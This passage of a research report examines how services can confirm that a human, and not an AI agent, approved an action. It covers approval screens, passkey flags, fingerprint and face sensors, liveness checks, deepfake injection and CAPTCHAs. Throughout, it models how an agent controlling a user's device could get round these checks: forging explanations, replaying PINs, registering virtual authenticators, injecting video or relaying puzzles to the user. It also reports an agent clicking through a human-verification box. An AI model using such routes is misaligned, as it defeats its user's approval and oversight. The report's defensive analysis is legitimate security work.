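People who saw the explanations signed more of the low-risk requests, so the explanations didn't simply make people refuse more often. People who saw the standard screen rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5 for the unlimited permission, which more than a third of them signed.

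Qin and Duan report 128 participants in two equal groups, but some of their tests cover only 103, and the percentages fit groups of 52 and 51. With groups of that size, the drop for the phishing request is from 17 people to 9, which could plausibly be chance. The drop for the unlimited permission, from 19 to 5, is harder to attribute to chance. The study also can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the risk label, and participants mentioned the labels most. A red label helps only if the software recognises the danger. Because the prototype adds its explanation to a wallet in the browser, an agent that controlled the computer could rewrite the explanation.

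*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* separates some of these effects in a study where 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests from AI agents, half of them malicious. In one scenario, a user tells the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent copies individual invoice rows into a file and asks to send that. The screen shows the correct recipient and file name, so the approver needs to know how the agent made the file to spot the problem.

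Each volunteer used one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Malicious requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Exact details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

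The fourth screen showed the approver that the attachment contained material built from raw invoice rows and that the agent would send it to the auditor. The approver had to decide whether this broke the instructions. The screen's advantage over the full log is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from 19.7 percentage points fewer bad approvals to 3.8 points more. Only 20 people used each screen.

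Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the malicious requests. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, they approved 7 out of 30 with either the log or the summary. On average, half the requests the volunteers saw were malicious, whereas Dana might approve hundreds of genuine payments before she sees a false one, and would probably be less alert when it came.

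## Evidence that a person operated the device

Suppose Dana's phone shows the right payment, and a few seconds later the service receives a signed approval. The service can't directly observe whether a person or a program answered the request, so that has to be inferred from what the phone requires before it signs.

### From a tap to a fingerprint

A tap on the screen is the weakest evidence, because it may have come from an agent on the phone.

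A touch on a security key is better evidence because the key's sensor responds to physical contact, which software can't fake, so somebody must have been at the key when it signed. But the sensor accepts anyone's touch, and that person may have thought they were approving something else, such as a login.

Most buttons on a phone report to the operating system, so malicious software in the operating system could fake a press. Apple's *Secure intent and connections to the Secure Enclave* describes a physical link, on every iPhone since the iPhone X, from a button to the Secure Enclave, the phone's isolated security processor. Even software in the kernel can't imitate the link's signal. To pay with Apple Pay using Face ID, the owner has to make a deliberate movement, double-pressing the side button, because a face match alone could succeed while she is merely looking at her phone. On devices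 with Touch ID, the fingerprint scan counts as confirmation.

The name "secure intent" slightly overstates what the link shows, which is that somebody pressed the button. What they intended depends on the prompt they were answering. Apple names two uses for secure intent, Apple Pay and pairing a keyboard that has a fingerprint sensor. On iPhones, Countersign relies on a face or fingerprint match instead.

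A PIN shows that whoever entered it knew it, so its value depends on where people type it. A typical YubiKey has no keypad, so Dana has to enter its PIN on her computer. An agent that controls the computer can record the PIN the first time she types it and supply it from then on, needing only a touch of the key.

Dana can't share a fingerprint as easily as a PIN. When she enrols a finger, the phone stores a template, a mathematical description of the print, and compares later readings with it. On Apple devices, the Secure Enclave makes this comparison and, according to Apple, reports only that a match is valid. The service never receives an image of the finger, which protects Dana's privacy but also prevents the service from checking whose finger it was. At most, the service can tell that the sensor accepted something as an enrolled finger.

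### The presence and verification flags

The data a passkey signs includes two one-bit flags. The user-presence flag means the authenticator detected a simple gesture, such as a touch. The user-verification flag means it also checked its user, for instance with a PIN, fingerprint or face. A service that needs more than a touch has to require user verification and confirm that the second flag is set.

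The second flag doesn't record which check the authenticator used. WebAuthn leaves the method to the device, and many devices offer several. FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), the rules for certifying biometric sensors, describes an authenticator that allows five fingerprint or face attempts and then switches to a PIN. A phone could therefore set the same flag for Dana's fingerprint and for a PIN her son knows. According to Android's *Biometrics*, an app on the phone can find out whether the user presented a biometric or entered the screen lock. The service receives this information only if the app sends it.

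W3C assumes that each authenticator has one user, and treats several people who share it as the same user. The flag therefore refers only to the authenticator's user, and the service has to know from enrolment that this user is Dana. The standard also forbids a service from relying on the flag the first time a passkey sets it, because the service has no reason yet to trust the authenticator's check. The service should first authenticate the user in another, equally strong way.

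In the introduction to the standard, W3C goes further than the flags do by describing a login response as "proving the presence and consent of the user" who registered the passkey. That consent is to the login, and neither flag shows that the user read a payment order.

Dana's key signs the flags, so the agent can't change them afterwards. But an authenticator can be a program that sets both flags with nobody present. Browsers include virtual authenticators for testing websites, and a tester can make one behave as if the user had consented and passed verification. If the agent registered a passkey from such an authenticator under Dana's name, every approval signed with it would have both flags set.

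Attestation is the main defence against this. It identifies the model of authenticator, and the service can look up how that model works in a public database run by the FIDO Alliance. For certified sensors, the database also lists how well they resist fakes. However, sensor certification is optional at the lower two levels of FIDO authenticator certification, according to Biometric Update's *Elan gets Level 2 FIDO Biometric Component Certification from Fime*.

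On Android, the service doesn't need to rely on the flag if the key's attestation certificate shows that every signature requires a biometric, as Countersign's does. Developers can instead make a key usable for a set time after one unlock, during which an agent on the phone could obtain more signatures without another fingerprint.

Even with the strictest setting, the service gets no evidence of what was on the screen. It has to trust the app and the operating system for that, as Breckenridge and colleagues found with Countersign.

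### How often a sensor accepts the wrong finger

Two error rates measure how often a fingerprint or face sensor accepts the wrong person. The false acceptance rate is the proportion of attempts that succeed when other people present their own finger or face without trying to deceive the sensor. The spoof acceptance rate is the proportion that succeed when someone presents a fake, such as a moulded fingerprint or a photograph, which is called a presentation attack.

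The first rate reveals little about the second. The FIDO Alliance warns that the false acceptance rate gives no information about what happens when somebody mounts a dedicated attack. Android has therefore measured both since version 9, and it sorts sensors into three classes mainly by how often they accept fakes. The two schemes set these limits:

| Scheme and level | False acceptance | Spoof acceptance |
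|---|---|---|
| Android Class 3 (strong) | 1 in 50,000 | Up to 7% |
| Android Class 2 (weak) | 1 in 50,000 | 7–20% |
| Android Class 1 (convenience) | 1 in 50,000 | 20–30% |
| FIDO BioLevel 1 | 1 in 100 | 15% |
| FIDO BioLevel 1+ | 1 in 10,000 | 15% |
| FIDO BioLevel 2 | 1 in 100 | 7% |
| FIDO BioLevel 2+ | 1 in 10,000 | 7% |

The FIDO limit of 1 in 100 is high partly because the test is small. Laboratories can test for BioLevels 1 and 2 with as few as 25 people, which is too few to demonstrate a very low error rate, so the manufacturer must also document a rate of 1 in 10,000 or better from its own data. The "plus" levels require at least 245 people.

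When Google introduced its strong and weak categories, it chose 7% as a starting point for the limit because most fingerprint sensors scored about that, according to the Android Developers Blog (2018). Some sensors do much better, such as the Elan fingerprint sensor covered by Biometric Update, which accepted fewer than 1% of fakes in 2,100 attempts.

The two 7% limits also apply differently, which matters because an attacker would pick the kind of fake that works best. FIDO laboratories test 14 kinds of fake, and a sensor must stay within the limit for each one. Android applies its 7% limit to the overall rate and lets a Class 3 sensor accept a particular kind of fake up to 40% of the time, although it strongly recommends 7% there too.

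Only Class 3 biometrics or the screen lock can unlock keys in Android's secure key store. Class 3 also requires that an attacker who controls the kernel can't feed synthetic data to the fingerprint or face check. An agent in control of the phone's operating system could draw a false request on the screen, but it would still need a physical finger or face at the sensor to pass the biometric check.

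### If the phone is stolen or shared

Suppose a thief takes Dana's phone and tries to unlock it with his own fingers. Apple's *Optic ID, Face ID, Touch ID, passcodes, and passwords* gives the chance that a random person could unlock a device as less than 1 in 50,000 with Touch ID and less than 1 in a million with Face ID. The device requires the passcode after five failed attempts, so the thief's chance with Touch ID is at most about 1 in 10,000.

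He would do better with a copy of Dana's finger, and the phone's own glass probably carries her prints. Android's instructions for testers describe lifting prints from a surface and recommend gelatin, wood glue and latex paint for making fakes. If a fake works 7% of the time and the thief gets five independent attempts, he succeeds with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.07)^5 \approx 30\%.$$

With a fake that works 40% of the time, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 92%. Both figures are rough, because five attempts with the same fake aren't independent. If the first four fail, the fifth probably will too.

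The passcode may be the easier target, since the thief could have watched Dana enter it. If her approval key accepts only biometrics, the passcode doesn't unlock the key directly, but it usually lets him add his own fingerprint, which he could then use to unlock it. An app on either kind of phone can prevent this by making the key permanently unusable when anyone adds a new fingerprint or face. Dana then has to register a new key with the service, even if she was only adding another of her own fingerprints.

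Each additional finger also gives a stranger another chance of a match. For $B$ enrolled fingers, the FIDO Alliance calculates the false acceptance rate as

$$\mathrm{FAR}_B = 1 - (1 - \mathrm{FAR})^B.$$

A rate of 1 in 50,000 for one finger becomes about 1 in 25,000 for two and 1 in 10,000 for five. Apple publishes the same figure for five fingerprints.

A more serious problem is that the second finger may not be Dana's. Suppose her husband enrolled his thumb years ago so that he could look up directions while she drove. The published error rates don't apply to him, because the phone is correctly accepting an enrolled thumb. The service can't distinguish his approvals from hers. Making the key unusable after a new enrolment doesn't help, because his thumb was enrolled before the key was created. Dana's firm could instead give her a phone for approvals and check when she enrols that only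 her own fingers are on it.

Face ID is harder to share by accident because it allows only two enrolled appearances. But Apple says false matches are more likely between twins, between siblings who look alike and for children under 13, and it recommends a passcode for anyone who is worried.

None of these measures detects whether a person is using their finger willingly. Somebody could press Dana's thumb to the sensor while she sleeps, and even a perfect sensor would accept it because the thumb is alive and enrolled. The FIDO Alliance notes in its definitions that detecting fakes cannot be used to infer a person's intent.

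### Synced passkeys

Many passkeys, unlike the key discussed so far, don't stay in one phone, because their owners want to keep them when they replace the phone. The latest version of WebAuthn, now a completed standard according to the identity blog *self issued* (2026), distinguishes single-device passkeys from multi-device ones. Multi-device passkeys can be copied to other devices through a cloud account or by export. One flag in the signed data shows whether copying is allowed, and another shows whether a backup currently exists.

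Syncing keys suits logins, where losing a key is a common problem. Biometric Update reports that NIST, the US standards agency, revised its guidelines to drop a restriction on cloning authenticators so that organisations could sync keys.

For an approval gate, though, syncing can undo the separation between the phone and the agent. If Dana's password manager copies the passkey from her phone to her work computer, the key ends up on the platform the agent controls. The password manager may still require a click or a password before it signs, but the agent can supply either. Someone who breaks into her cloud account might also get a copy. The public key is the same in every case, so the service can't determine which device signed.

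*Agent Authenticator* recommends device-bound passkeys for approvers. A service can enforce this by rejecting any passkey flagged as copyable. It also has to check the attestation, because an attacker's program could falsify the flag.

### A-Tag and the movements of a hand

Fingerprint and face checks recognise a particular person, or at least an enrolled one. *A-Tag* (Gharib, Burns and Zizi, 2026) proposes a way to show that a living human was present without identifying them. Even when someone holds a phone still, their hand moves slightly because the nervous system keeps correcting the muscles. The phone's motion sensors can detect these tiny movements, and Gharib and colleagues expect them to be hard for a machine to reproduce.

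To tag a file, which could be Dana's payment order, the system works like this:

1. The app computes the file's hash.
2. It records the motion sensors for one second.
3. A program classifies the movement as human or not.
4. If the answer is "human", the app asks the phone's secure hardware to sign the hash together with a counter.

The whole process takes 1.1 to 1.4 seconds. Anyone can later check the tag against a public record of registered keys. Gharib and colleagues claim that a valid tag proves a live human triggered the signing of that exact file. They explicitly don't claim to show who the person was, whether that person looked at the file, or when the signing happened. To prevent replays, a payment service would have to put a fresh challenge in the file.

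The evidence for the central step, the motion check, is thin. In *A-Tag*, Gharib and colleagues report that the check wrongly accepted 0.015% of 61,000 attempts on Android, or about nine, and none of 40,000 on iPhones. Both figures come from an anonymous preprint still under review. Their significance depends heavily on whether the attempts involved phones lying on a table or a motor replaying a recorded tremor, but *A-Tag* doesn't describe the attempts. It also doesn't report how often the check rejects genuine people. The paper's own experiments measure speed and how well the system recognises images after cropping or compression. All three authors work for Aerendir Mobile, which develops this kind of motion-based technology, so they have a commercial interest in the result.

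The design also offers weaker protection than a fingerprint check on Android, because the phone's secure hardware protects A-Tag's key but the app decides whether the movement was human. One of the paper's proofs attributes this decision to the hardware, which contradicts the paper's description of the system. Gharib and colleagues have to assume that nobody can tamper with the app or inject false sensor readings through software, but an agent that controlled the operating system might do both.

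Even if the classifier never makes a mistake, the motion check can't show that Dana approved a payment, because she only has to be holding her phone to pass it. An agent on the phone could request a tag while she was reading the news. The tag would prove that a living person was holding the phone when it signed the payment, even though Dana had never heard of the payment. The app could require her to tap a button first, but the agent could also do that.

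## Checking from a distance that a face is alive

When Dana's phone checks her fingerprint or face, it does the comparison itself and reports to the service only that something matched. A service can instead require live images of her face, sent over the network from her phone or webcam. Software run by the service or a specialist company then checks whether the images show a living person. Many systems also compare the face with the portrait on an identity document.

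Banks use these remote checks when people open accounts. An approval gate would most naturally use them at enrolment. The service can check that the person registering a phone is Dana, as Breckenridge and colleagues suggest, and check again when she replaces it. iProov's experimental protocol goes further and ties proof of human presence to individual actions.

A matching face is not enough, because Dana's face isn't secret. Anybody can find her photograph on her firm's website. *Challenges in Biometrics* (Schuckers, 2026) quotes a line from 2001 on this point: "It Is 'Liveness', Not Secrecy, That Counts."

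### How the checks work

A passive check needs only a selfie or short video from Dana. The software looks for signs of a fake, such as paper texture, screen glare or unnatural colours. In video, it can also look for the slight changes in skin colour that come with each heartbeat. Most recent systems are neural networks trained on examples of real and fake faces, so they can miss kinds of fake that those examples didn't include.

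In other checks, the service picks a few actions at random, such as turning the head to the left, smiling or covering one eye, and Dana has to perform them within a time limit. A video recorded last week probably won't contain the right actions in the right order.

A coloured-light test works similarly but needs no effort from her. Her screen flashes a random sequence of colours, and the software checks that the light reflected from her skin changes in the same order.

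Depth sensing can distinguish a face from a flat photograph, but it needs special hardware that most webcams lack. Apple's Face ID camera projects a pattern onto the face and measures its three-dimensional shape. Schuckers notes that it also mixes depth measurements and ordinary images in a random order, to make responses harder to prepare in advance. One substitute for depth sensing is to film the face from very close, where perspective makes the nose of a real face look too big.

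Like the random challenge that a passkey signs, random gestures and colours are hard to predict, so a recording is hard to reuse. But signing the passkey's challenge takes a key that only Dana's device holds, whereas any program that can draw her face convincingly and quickly enough can answer a request to turn left.

### Fakes in front of the camera and fakes behind it

In a presentation attack on a face check, somebody holds a printed photograph, a mask or a phone playing a video up to a real camera. An injection attack bypasses the camera and feeds images directly into the software. *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), a specification from the European standards committee CEN, defines an injection attack as replacing the captured sample before the system extracts the features it will compare. The older ISO/IEC 30107 standards describe nine points where somebody could attack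 a biometric system, but cover only fakes presented to the sensor.

Attackers can inject video with a virtual camera, a program that the computer treats as a webcam. Phones are open to similar attacks. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026) cites a demonstration by Carta and colleagues in which a modified Android phone fed recorded or synthetic video to an identity-checking app.

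A camera pointed at a physical fake may pick up the edges of the paper or the pixels of the screen. Injected images need not contain any such signs. If the agent saved the video from Dana's last genuine check and injects it today, the video shows a real, living face, and no analysis of the images alone can expose an exact copy. Asking for a random gesture would expose it, but the agent can then try to generate video of Dana making that gesture.

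The service therefore has to know whether the images came from a real camera through unmodified software. It can't assume this on Dana's work computer, because the agent controls the computer and everything the webcam sends through it. Breckenridge and colleagues proved that no gate can be secure if all messages pass through the agent's platform and software can imitate the human's part. A remote face check is meant to give Dana a part that software can't imitate, so its security depends on how good the imitations are.

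Faked video calls can already fool people. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) mentions a widely reported case in which someone authorised a transfer of 25 million dollars after a video call with a fake chief financial officer. Injection attacks are also easier to repeat than presentation attacks. Experts from the European Association for Biometrics, quoted in Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*, describe presentation attacks as mostly manual and small in scale, whereas an attacker who has found a way to inject images can do it repeatedly.

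### Two kinds of mistake

ISO/IEC 30107-3, the standard for testing detection of presentation attacks, defines two error rates. Both have unwieldy names. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the system accepts as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine attempts that it rejects as attacks:

$$\mathrm{APCER} = \frac{\text{attacks accepted}}{\text{attacks made}}, \qquad \mathrm{BPCER} = \frac{\text{genuine attempts rejected}}{\text{genuine attempts made}}.$$

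Both rates are needed to judge a system, since one that rejects everybody accepts no attacks. Detection software usually gives each session a score, and its owner chooses the score at which it rejects a session. A stricter setting lowers the first rate and raises the second. Researchers often report the equal error rate, which is the value of both rates at the setting where they are equal.

Researchers also use these rates for injection attacks, although the standard doesn't cover them.

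### How often real people fail

In *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (2026), Howard, Plesh and colleagues measured how often commercial liveness checks reject real people. In September 2024 they photographed 634 paid volunteers with an iPhone 14, a Google Pixel 7 and a Samsung Galaxy S22. They then ran the images through passive systems from nine vendors, who had set them to reject about 1% of real people. A system passed if it rejected fewer than 3% on every phone.

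| Conditions | Average rejected | Median rejected | Systems that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office light, staff guiding the volunteer | 4% | 0% | 7 of 9 |
| Good light, app takes the picture automatically | 8% | 2% | 4 of 9 |
| Near darkness, staff guiding the volunteer | 14% | 4% | 1 of 9 |

Individual results differed widely from the averages. One system rejected nobody in office light, but in near darkness it rejected 66% of people using the iPhone and 4% of people using the Samsung. Another rejected 44% of people using the Samsung even in office light. Howard and colleagues estimate that darkness raises the odds of a wrongful rejection about fourfold and that automatic capture doubles them. The estimate for automatic capture is less certain because the light in that test was also warmer and came more from the front.

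Dana would use the check without staff to help her, perhaps in a dim hotel room, so the lower two rows of the table are closer to her situation. Howard and colleagues did not test any attacks, but they warn that the owner of a fragile system may loosen it to stop complaints, and it will then catch fewer attacks in good light too.

Active liveness checks, which require the user to do something, can be harder for genuine users to pass than passive ones. The US Department of Homeland Security tested six active systems and 15 passive ones with 660 people. According to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&amp;T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*, the active systems accepted between 41% and 94% of genuine users, with a median of 85%. The median passive system made no errors with genuine users, though the worst accepted only 62%.

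### Which fakes get through

The largest of these comparisons by number of programs is NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023), which tested 82 passive programs from 45 developers on stored images the developers had never seen. NIST used nine types of attack, some meant to impersonate another person and some only to avoid recognition. Several developers' programs were good at detecting printed photographs, replayed images and flexible silicone masks, but every program had high error rates on other types of attack. All nine types were already public knowledge, so developers could have prepared for them.

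Ngan and colleagues did not test depth cameras, coloured light or requested movements, so their results don't show whether those methods would have caught the fakes that the passive programs missed.

How well a detector handles a new kind of fake depends heavily on its training. *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks* (Manasa, Patwardhan and colleagues, 2025) tested five published detectors on stretchable fabric masks printed with a face. None had been trained on such masks. When people wore the masks on the face, equal error rates ranged from about 2% for the best detector to 17% for the worst. The worst detector's rate also varied widely with the public image collections it was trained on. When people wore the masks on the back of the head, that detector's rate rose to 28%, and the rate of the detector that had been best rose to 6%.

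Testers in the Homeland Security trial made more than 1,200 presentation attacks. Two active and two passive systems stopped them all. The median system accepted 2% of the simplest fakes, printed photographs and screens, but one system accepted 88%.

The department ran a second trial in 2025, the Remote Identity Validation Rally, with six active and 12 passive systems. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that the leading passive system, from Paravision, accepted 1.7% of attacks and rejected under 0.5% of genuine users. The leading active system, from Idemia, accepted 3.3% and rejected 4.8%. Paravision's system took 2.3 seconds, while Idemia's averaged 23 seconds per transaction. None of the other 11 passive systems met the department's limit for accepting attacks.

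Paravision (2026) says that its system outperformed the best active one in both security and user experience. The claim is fair for Idemia's system, but another active system accepted no attacks. That system exceeded the 5% limit on rejecting genuine users by about one percentage point, but a firm guarding large payments might well prefer it.

Testers often grade fakes by the time, skill and equipment each one requires. In the FIDO Alliance's grading, level A includes a printed photograph, level B a paper mask or a moving video, and level C a silicone mask or a deepfake shown on a screen. The second Homeland Security trial also used classes A to C. In Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR’s biometric PAD track*, the company Aware says that its active system blocked every class A and B attack, and that its passive system blocked every class C attack. The two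 systems did best against different classes, so how hard an attack is to carry out doesn't determine how hard it is to detect.

### Gestures against live face swaps

These trials used fakes held up to a camera. Firc and colleagues tested injection instead. A person sits in front of a webcam, software replaces their face with Dana's in live video, and a virtual camera sends the result to the service. If the service asks for a nod, the person nods and the false face nods too.

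Six volunteers recorded 108 sessions, of which 36 were genuine and 72 were attacks. Half the attacks used DeepFaceLive and half used FaceFusion. In each session, the volunteer held still for two seconds and then made five to nine random gestures. A detector that had never been trained on either program scored the images for signs of a fake.

Firc and colleagues report the results as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher fake score than a randomly chosen genuine session. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.878 while people held still and averaged 0.988 over all the gestures.

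| What the person did | AUC against DeepFaceLive | AUC against FaceFusion |
|---|---|---|
| Held still | 0.847 | 0.910 |
| Changed expression | 0.871 | 0.924 |
| Turned or leaned the head | 0.927 | 0.943 |
| Covered part of the face | 0.882 | 0.840 |
| Two at once, such as turning while covering the mouth | 0.932 | 0.867 |

Facial expressions made no clear difference, but covering the face made FaceFusion harder to detect. Firc and colleagues suspect the cause is an optional feature that leaves hands and other objects in front of the face unaltered, but they didn't test FaceFusion without it. Earlier research found that covering the face exposes face swaps, so a challenge that worked against older tools may help an attacker who uses a newer one.

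With only six people, most differences between single gestures and holding still are small enough to be due to chance. The overall improvement is more convincing, but some of it may come from the extra footage, because the experiment had no equally long period of holding still.

The complete system, which also required people to perform each gesture correctly, accepted two of the 72 attacks and rejected four of the 36 genuine sessions. Attackers took longer to satisfy it, with a median of 4.0 seconds per gesture using DeepFaceLive and 3.6 using FaceFusion, compared with 3.1 for genuine users. Part of the delay comes from generating the false face, so faster hardware could reduce it. The true difference is hard to judge because Firc and colleagues excluded sessions that ran out of time, without recording how many there were.

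In each of these attacks, a living person was moving in front of a real camera, so even a perfect liveness test would have passed them all. The detector was useful because it checked for flaws that face-swapping software leaves in the images.

### Checking the camera instead of the face

A service concerned about injection could check whether the camera is real. *Virtual camera detection* (Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this through the browser. A website requests various picture sizes and frame rates, including odd ones such as a height of 1,001 pixels, and records what the camera delivers and how long the change takes. A physical camera needs time to reconfigure its hardware, while a virtual one may switch almost at once or report a change that it hasn't made.

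In one pair of sessions, the real camera took more than 50 times as long as the virtual one for four of the six requests. It also delivered the 1,001-pixel picture, while the virtual camera stayed at 360 pixels.

No single sign works for every camera and browser, so Kurmankhojayev and colleagues trained a program on data of this kind from 30,000 genuine and 2,812 attack sessions. These were its error rates at three settings:

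| Virtual cameras accepted | Genuine users rejected |
|---|---|
| 10% | 14.6% |
| 1% | 68.3% |
| 0.1% | 91.7% |

To catch 99% of attacks, the program has to turn away two-thirds of real users, so it is hard to see why Kurmankhojayev and colleagues, who work for the verification company Verigram, describe its rate of false alarms as low. They report that more training data improved the program noticeably, but they give no figures. The results may also slightly overstate how well the program works. On Linux computers, 225 of the 234 sessions were attacks, so a program could have scored well on those sessions just by recognising Linux.

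They recommend a loose setting with other checks behind it. Suppose the service combines the first setting with a liveness check that accepts 2% of attacks and rejects 3% of real people, and a session has to pass both. If their mistakes are independent, the combination accepts only $0.10 \times 0.02 = 0.2\%$ of attacks. But it rejects

$$1 - (1 - 0.146)(1 - 0.03) \approx 17\%$$

of real people. Each extra check blocks some attacks and some of the firm's own staff.

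The method also relies on information from the browser. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues accept that an attacker could falsify this information, but think doing so would probably take more effort than it is worth. That judgement looks weaker for an AI agent that controls the browser and writes code well. Their study excludes attacks that overwrite the video after it leaves the camera, which don't need a virtual camera.

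*Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal* also examines evidence outside the image, in this case readings from the phone's motion sensors. A handheld phone moves while it takes a selfie, and injected video may not come with believable motion readings. As with A-Tag's tremor test, an agent that controls the operating system might falsify the readings.

A camera that signed its own images would give much better evidence. Experts at the European Association for Biometrics say such signing is technically possible but unlikely to become mandatory soon, and that many consumer cameras remain unprotected.

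An attested phone partly solves this, because it gives the service some evidence that the app and operating system are unmodified. But such a phone can usually also check a fingerprint in secure hardware, which leaves much less room for injection. Unlike the fingerprint check, the remote check compares the person's face with an identity document. This comparison is useful when Dana enrols or replaces a phone, but it adds little to her fortieth approval of the day.

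### Standards for testing against injection

CEN's specification CEN/TS 18099 sets out how to test a system against injected images. CEN approved it provisionally in October 2024 for an initial three years. It covers the injection method and the false image, but not the evaluation of secure chips and other cryptographic protection. Dana's firm therefore can't use a certificate under this specification to judge how well a phone protects its keys or attestations.

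Laboratories have begun to offer tests of injection attack detection. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) reports that iBeta, a testing company, started in 2026, across several platforms and levels of difficulty. ETSI TS 119 461, a European specification for identity checking, already requires evidence of such testing.

The international counterpart, ISO/IEC 25456, was still a working draft in June 2026, according to ISO's *Biometric data injection attack detection*. Biometric Update reports that publication is planned for 2027. A separate project, described in ISO's *Biometric deepfake attack detection*, is at an even earlier stage and is meant to cover how laboratories test and report deepfake detection.

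### What the error rates mean in use

Suppose a service runs a liveness check 100,000 times, and 100 of those sessions are attacks. The check accepts 2% of attacks and rejects 3% of real people, which would have put it among the best in the second Homeland Security trial.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 2 | 98 | 100 |
| Real people | 96,903 | 2,997 | 99,900 |
| All sessions | 96,905 | 3,095 | 100,000 |

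Only 98 of the 3,095 rejections, about 3%, are attacks. Staff who investigate each rejection will almost always find a real person, and will probably start letting people through without checking. Only about one in 48,000 acceptances is an attack, but that is mostly because attacks are rare in the example. If an attacker has taken over Dana's agent, nearly every session it starts may be an attack, and the service has no way to detect that the proportion has changed.

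Repeated attempts also help the attacker. If each try succeeds with probability 2%, independently of the others, then the chance of at least one success in 50 is

$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^{50} \approx 64\%.$$

Repeated tries with the same mask aren't independent, just as with a copied fingerprint, but an attacker using injection can have software change the image each time and keep trying for hours. The service should limit failures on each account, as with six-digit codes, and also track total failures across accounts, because an attacker willing to steal from anyone can try once on each of 50 accounts.

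A perfect test result is weaker evidence than it appears. Suppose a laboratory makes 150 attacks and the system stops all of them. If its true acceptance rate were 2%, the chance of this result would still be

$$(1 - 0.02)^{150} \approx 5\%.$$

The usual 95% confidence limit is therefore about 2%, even though nothing got through. As a rule of thumb, if none of $n$ independent attacks succeeds, the upper limit is about $3/n$, so showing a success rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 attacks. The limit also applies only to the fakes that the laboratory used. BixeLab, a testing laboratory, warns in Biometric Update's *Level 3 biometric PAD tests are spiking* that people often compare or summarise results outside the conditions that produced them.

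### Unequal error rates

An average rejection rate can also hide large differences between groups. If a system rejects 12% of a group that makes up a tenth of its users and 2% of everyone else, its overall rejection rate is 3%.

In the first Homeland Security trial, the active systems made errors with 9% of genuine users aged 18 to 45 and 20% of those aged 46 and over. If two attempts were independent, an older employee would fail both 4% of the time and a younger one less than 1%. But someone who struggles to follow the instructions once will often struggle again, so the gap in lockouts between the two age groups may be larger.

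In the same trial, impostors from their victim's demographic group were ten times more likely to pass the face match than impostors chosen at random. The risk from a colleague who resembles Dana in age, sex and ethnicity is therefore higher than the published rate.

Small studies can't reveal much about such differences. All six people in the face-swap experiment came from one broad ethnic group, and all the genuine participants in the nylon mask study were Asian. A firm buying a check should ask for both error rates broken down by age, skin tone and sex, with the number of people behind each figure.

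The firm needs another way to let in people whom the face check rejects, so that they can still work. This fallback has to be at least as secure as the face check, because an attacker can fail the check on purpose to reach it. Meeting in person is a good choice, though it inconveniences the people whom the software already serves worst.

### CAPTCHAs

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for computers, such as reading distorted letters or picking out the pictures that contain a bicycle. It is attractive as a simple test for a human because it requires no camera and reveals nothing about who the person is.

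How much a correct answer tells the service depends on how often people and agents get it right:

$$\frac{P(\text{human} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{agent} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{human})}{P(\text{agent})} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{human})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{agent})}.$$

If 90% of people and 1% of agents pass a puzzle, passing multiplies the odds that the user is human by 90. If agents improve to 60%, it multiplies them by only 1.5. Given three tries, such an agent has a 94% chance of passing, which makes the puzzle almost worthless. Designers can't simply make the puzzle harder, because people aren't getting better at puzzles, and tired people and those with poor eyesight would fail a harder one before a good model did.

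By 2025 agents were passing some of these checks in ordinary use. In July 2025, a user posted screenshots of OpenAI's ChatGPT agent ticking a "Verify you are human" box from the internet company Cloudflare and explaining that this step was necessary to prove it wasn't a bot. The agent had passed a test meant to keep programs out, though it hadn't solved a hard puzzle, because the box relies mainly on signs from the browser. By 2026 Breckenridge and colleagues were assuming in their security analysis that current agents could solve CAPTCHAs.

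Checks that request a gesture can become less reliable in the same way, since they also test whether the other side can do what a person can. Schuckers describes a demonstration at the 2025 Authenticate conference in which a real-time deepfake impersonated the keynote speaker. Holding a hand over the face once exposed face swaps, but in 2026 it made FaceFusion harder to detect.

Even a puzzle that no machine could solve would not protect Dana's payment, because the agent could relay it to her under a pretext, as with the six-digit code, or pay a stranger to solve it. A signature from her phone requires a key that the agent doesn't have, so it avoids this weakness and doesn't depend on the agent being less capable than Dana.

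## Proof of personhood and what happens when credentials are lent or sold

A liveness check can show that a living person is in front of the camera, but the same person can pass it a hundred times and open a hundred accounts. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a US government consultation on internet regulation in 2017, which received nearly 18 million comments from bots. Proof of personhood limits each person to one account or credential, ideally without revealing who they are.

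The idea of proof of personhood came from cryptocurrencies. In Bitcoin, influence over the shared ledger depends on computing power, and in many newer systems it depends on how many coins someone owns. *Proof-of-Personhood* (Borge, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues, 2017) proposed that it should depend on being a person. People would gather at the same time, and everyone present would register one key.

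In *What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, compared several projects that had tried to put proof of personhood into practice. He described it as a limited form of identity, which asserts that a real person controls an account and that this person controls no other account.

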